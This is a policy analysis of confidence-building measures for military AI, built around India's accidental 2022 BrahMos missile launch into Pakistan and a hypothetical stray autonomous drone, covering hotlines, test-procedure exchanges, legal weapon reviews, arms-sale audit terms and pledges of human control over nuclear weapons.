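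Clary thinks India's delay appears to contradict the 1991 agreement. But India could partly defend the delay, because the agreement requires the two sides to investigate first and then report the results through diplomats, and it sets no deadline. A 2005 agreement is more exact, requiring 72 hours' notice of a missile test (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*), but it covers only ballistic missiles. A better rule for accidents would require a call within minutes, even if the caller knows only that a weapon is missing.

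A call might not have reached the right person before the missile landed. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight time from northern or central India to Pakistani territory at two to five minutes. But Pakistan also had to decide whether to retaliate. USIP, an American peace institute, mentions reports that Pakistan prepared a strike and then held back. Clary cites accounts that Pakistani authorities considered retaliating until they found no meaningful damage at the crash site. India had not reassured them before then. If the missile had landed during the 2019 crisis, when Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot, they might not have waited to inspect the wreckage.

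India has given two explanations for its accidental firing of a BrahMos missile. In August 2022 an inquiry blamed three officers for departing from procedure, and the air force dismissed them, as Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. In a later court filing, the air force said that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, according to Organiser's *IAF discloses factors behind accidental firing of BrahMos Missile* (2024). The two accounts are compatible, because leaving the connectors attached could itself have broken the rules. But the attached connectors better explain how a launch was possible than why it happened.

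Pakistan was not satisfied and demanded a joint investigation three days after the launch, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022). It asked why the missile had turned, whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism, and whether India's armed forces or "some rogue elements" had handled it, according to BOL News (2022). When India closed its inquiry, the ministry objected that individual human error could not excuse "systemic loopholes", as Newsweek Pakistan's *Pakistan rejects India's closure of probe into accidental missile firing* reported. Some Pakistani experts still did not believe India's account after it had named the procedure involved and dismissed three officers. Kazmi, writing for a strategic studies centre in Islamabad after one of those officers had gone to court, concluded that the launch was most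 likely deliberate.

### If the missile had been a drone

Suppose the stray weapon had been an armed autonomous drone that patrols the Indian side of the border. It crosses into Pakistan at 150 kilometres an hour, ignores a recall order and begins to circle a radar station 100 kilometres inside the country. The flight from the border takes 40 minutes, which leaves time for a phone call. It also gives Pakistani officers 40 minutes to watch the drone behave as if it were looking for a target. They would need to know:

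- where the drone is and where it is heading
- whether it is armed, and with what
- whether anyone can still steer, recall or destroy it
- what it was sent to do and what it may attack without asking
- how it reacts when someone jams it or flies close to it
- whether other drones run the same software, and whether they are on the ground

India could give the drone's position and describe its weapons, but it might not yet know whether the software had misread the landscape or a hacker had taken over. That would make Pakistan's question about rogue elements even harder to answer than in 2022.

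A bare message that the drone has malfunctioned would not reassure Pakistan much, since an attacker could send the same one. It would be more convincing if India gave the drone's live position and invited Pakistan to shoot it down, because an attacker would usually want to keep the drone flying. Suppose Pakistani officers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the flight is deliberate. An honest government would manage to send such a message in 80% of accidents, and an attacker would send one in 10% of attacks. If the message arrives, the chance that the flight is deliberate falls to

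(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 3%.

If no message arrives, the chance of an attack rises to about 53%. Once two countries have a working channel, silence looks like evidence of an attack, so a hotline that nobody answers at night could be worse than having no hotline.

A state could also abuse the channel by sending cheap drones across the border, reporting each one as lost, and recording which radars switch on. The agreement could discourage this by requiring a state to ground a type of drone after its second stray flight in a year.

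Even if India were honest, it would find the drone harder to explain than the missile. An investigator can photograph a connector that was left attached, and anyone can understand how to avoid that mistake. The drone may have no broken part. Engineers might replay its flight in a simulator a hundred times and see it turn back at the border every time, because the recording left out a detail that mattered. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that engineers struggle to trace failures when nobody can explain how a system reached its output. India might truthfully say it doesn't know why the drone crossed the border, but a government with something to hide would say the same.

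A software fault also casts doubt on the rest of the fleet. A connector left attached on one launcher is weak evidence about the others, but any drone running the same software might also cross the border. India could ground them all, and Pakistan could partly check this on its radar. The gesture would be convincing because India would be accepting a gap in its patrols that Pakistan could see.

India could help investigators after an incident by giving a neutral party a cryptographic hash of the drone's software and of each flight log. Investigators could then check that nobody had altered the log, though reading it might reveal how well the drone's sensors work. India did not agree to a joint inquiry into its missile, so it would probably be even less willing to let Pakistani engineers inspect its drone's software.

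### What older agreements managed to keep secret

A first notice of a failure would contain mostly facts that the neighbour can see or will soon discover. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, its initial silence protected few secrets, because Pakistan had tracked the missile and held the wreckage. Officers will object that every report of a failure shows an enemy where to strike, but a description of the cause can come later and remain general.

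The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar compromise in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. After a series of accidents in the 1960s, they set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, without requiring either side to explain how its radar worked. Their navies met regularly to discuss incidents.

GC REAIM says the agreement dramatically reduced the risk of unintended clashes, though it gives no figures, and thinks it succeeded because it dealt with one specific route to a war that neither side wanted. Soviet warships still deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988, so the agreement offers more hope of preventing accidents than provocations. It is also a better precedent for rules about what drones do near a border than for rules about how their software makes decisions, because Pakistan can't observe Indian software making a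 decision the way two crews can both see a near-collision.

India and Pakistan also share sensitive information, exchanging lists of their nuclear installations every year under a 1988 pact not to attack them. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other’s nuclear installations* reports that the pact has lasted through periods of armed conflict.

Secrecy was one of several obstacles to a new agreement after the missile launch. Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) argues that the accident never became enough of a crisis to force an agreement. India preferred to correct its own procedures, since a joint agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. India also calls its cruise missiles non-nuclear and did not want them covered by rules made for nuclear ballistic missiles. A notice that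 covered every uncrewed weapon, without classifying any as nuclear, might avoid this last problem, but it would not give either government a political reason to sign.

GC REAIM also proposes a central repository of AI incidents. A repository would be riskier than a phone call because an enemy could look for patterns across many reports. Removing the countries' names would not help much if a report described a drone that only one country flies in high mountains.

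### Testing methods without test results

Engineers can compare how they test a system without revealing the results, though they would have to disclose procedures such as how many trials they run and how they simulate fog. GC REAIM wants governments to publish national testing standards and review one another's progress. Argüello suggests starting with exercises that involve no sensitive information, as nuclear operators do when they review one another's safety practices.

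The engineers would need a shared idea of what counts as an error and under which conditions, but not a shared theory of AI risk. Suppose two laboratories test the same civilian program on 1,000 pictures of lorries, 200 of them partly hidden by trees. The program finds 98% of the lorries in plain view and 40% of the hidden ones. One laboratory uses all the pictures and reports

(784 + 80) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86%.

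One laboratory counts the hidden lorries in its score, while the other discards them as unfair and reports 98%. Both figures are accurate, but a general who read only the two percentages might think the second laboratory had a better program.

An enemy could still learn something from the published procedures. If they list fog and snow but not smoke, the enemy would have an obvious reason to try smoke. A military could publish the basic tests and keep some conditions secret. A government might also train its software to do well on the shared pictures and then advertise the score, so the laboratories would need new pictures each year.

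India has gone furthest in this direction, since it has offered the principles of its ETAI framework to other governments as a basis for regulation. It could also share its test procedures without disclosing any results. Russia lists tests in real operating conditions among its methods of control but rejects "reliability" as a term for international talks. Russian engineers might accept an exchange on how to count errors more readily than Russian diplomats would accept a declaration that used the word "reliability".

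### Legal reviews without verdicts

Goussac and Boulanin describe legal reviews of weapons as both a way of applying the law and a confidence-building measure. A government could explain who conducts its reviews, at what stage, and what evidence the lawyers see, while keeping its verdicts on particular weapons secret. Russia already favours a voluntary exchange of good practice, and Israel told the UN that states should carry out legal reviews of military AI.

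Of the countries compared here, Article 36 binds only Russia and the Gulf monarchies, but lawyers from the others can still compare how they would review a weapon. Calling the exchange one on Article 36 would exclude them unnecessarily.

Goussac and Boulanin point out that the Protocol does not define a "new" weapon, and that military software changes often. If a drone receives an update every two weeks, a review that takes two months will be about four versions behind when it ends. Lawyers could compare views on which changes should trigger a fresh review, such as a new list of targets, and which should not, such as a corrected map.

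The safest way to compare how countries review weapons would be to describe the same fictional drone to every delegation and ask what its lawyers would want to know before approving it, since nobody would have to reveal a real weapon. The discussion might also expose a question the lawyers had missed, such as whether anyone had checked what the designers rewarded the software for doing.

A government could use the exchange to describe a careful procedure that it never follows. It could also cite its attendance as proof that its weapons are lawful. The organisers could ask for a redacted example of a review that led to a change in a weapon. A government could still invent one, but that would be harder than inventing a flow chart.

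### Safety and audit terms in arms sales

A buyer and a seller can agree on safety terms without waiting for a diplomatic conference. The contract can require the seller to share test results, allow audits, report faults and help investigate accidents. Goussac and Boulanin found that states seek assurance by testing systems themselves, hiring outside evaluators or relying on the supplier. They warn that demanding assurances is different from checking them, and they recommend that governments publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. A promised error rate means little unless the buyer and seller agree on what counts as a fault and under which conditions the rate applies.

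Argüello lists five questions for a government to answer before signing: who controls updates and remote access, which foreign laws bind the supplier, whether the buyer can test and audit the system, what happens after an incident, and whether the buyer can leave without losing the capability. These are good questions for buyers such as Azerbaijan and the Gulf states. A drone that passes every test in the desert may still be useless if a foreign government can order its maker to stop supporting it.

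The most valuable clause might require a maker to tell all its customers about a fault that one of them reports. The maker could send the repair first and withhold the details until customers had installed it, as software companies often do with security flaws. That would reduce the risk that a customer's enemy reads the warning and exploits the fault.

Sellers and buyers can both abuse audit and update rights. A seller with remote access might spy on its customer's drones or switch them off during a war, and a buyer might pass test data to a rival manufacturer. Contracts could limit this by letting the buyer approve each update and requiring sensitive tests to take place at a site that both sides supervise.

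Buyers in a hurry will find it hard to win such terms. Goussac and Boulanin describe Ukrainian units that can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products, and a US attempt to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Britain, their third case, has built a common platform for testing suppliers' models against the defence ministry's own benchmarks. The Gulf Cooperation Council could build a similar platform, which would make the "AI security protocols" that Soliman recommended more concrete. If its six member states shared a testing laboratory, each would pay less and have more influence over suppliers than it would by testing alone.

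On the selling side, Türkiye's proposal for registration systems is a useful start.

### Pledges on nuclear use

Governments can promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons while disclosing almost nothing. GC REAIM recommends agreeing on this "at a legally binding level", but then says governments could do it through national policy declarations, which would usually bind nobody else. Such declarations are more realistic than a binding agreement. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, although their governments disagree about much else.

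The commission counts Russia among the nuclear powers that have made such a commitment, but it cites no Russian text, only a paper by France, Britain and the United States and a news report about the American and Chinese presidents. Despite its missile officers' views, Russia voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the subject, as did Israel. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public pledge about how it would use them. Pakistan has asked for talks on a commitment to human control. India and Pakistan could each publish the same one-sentence commitment on the same day, so India would not have to sign a document that Pakistan had proposed.

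Nobody could verify the pledge from outside, and a government might make it only to embarrass a rival that refused. The pledge also depends on a shared understanding of what a human decision is. A president who approves a launch after 30 seconds because software reports incoming missiles has formally decided, and so has one who switches on an automatic retaliation system a week before a war. A more useful pledge would rule out automatic retaliation and require whoever makes the decision to have at least one warning from a source that does not depend on the same software.
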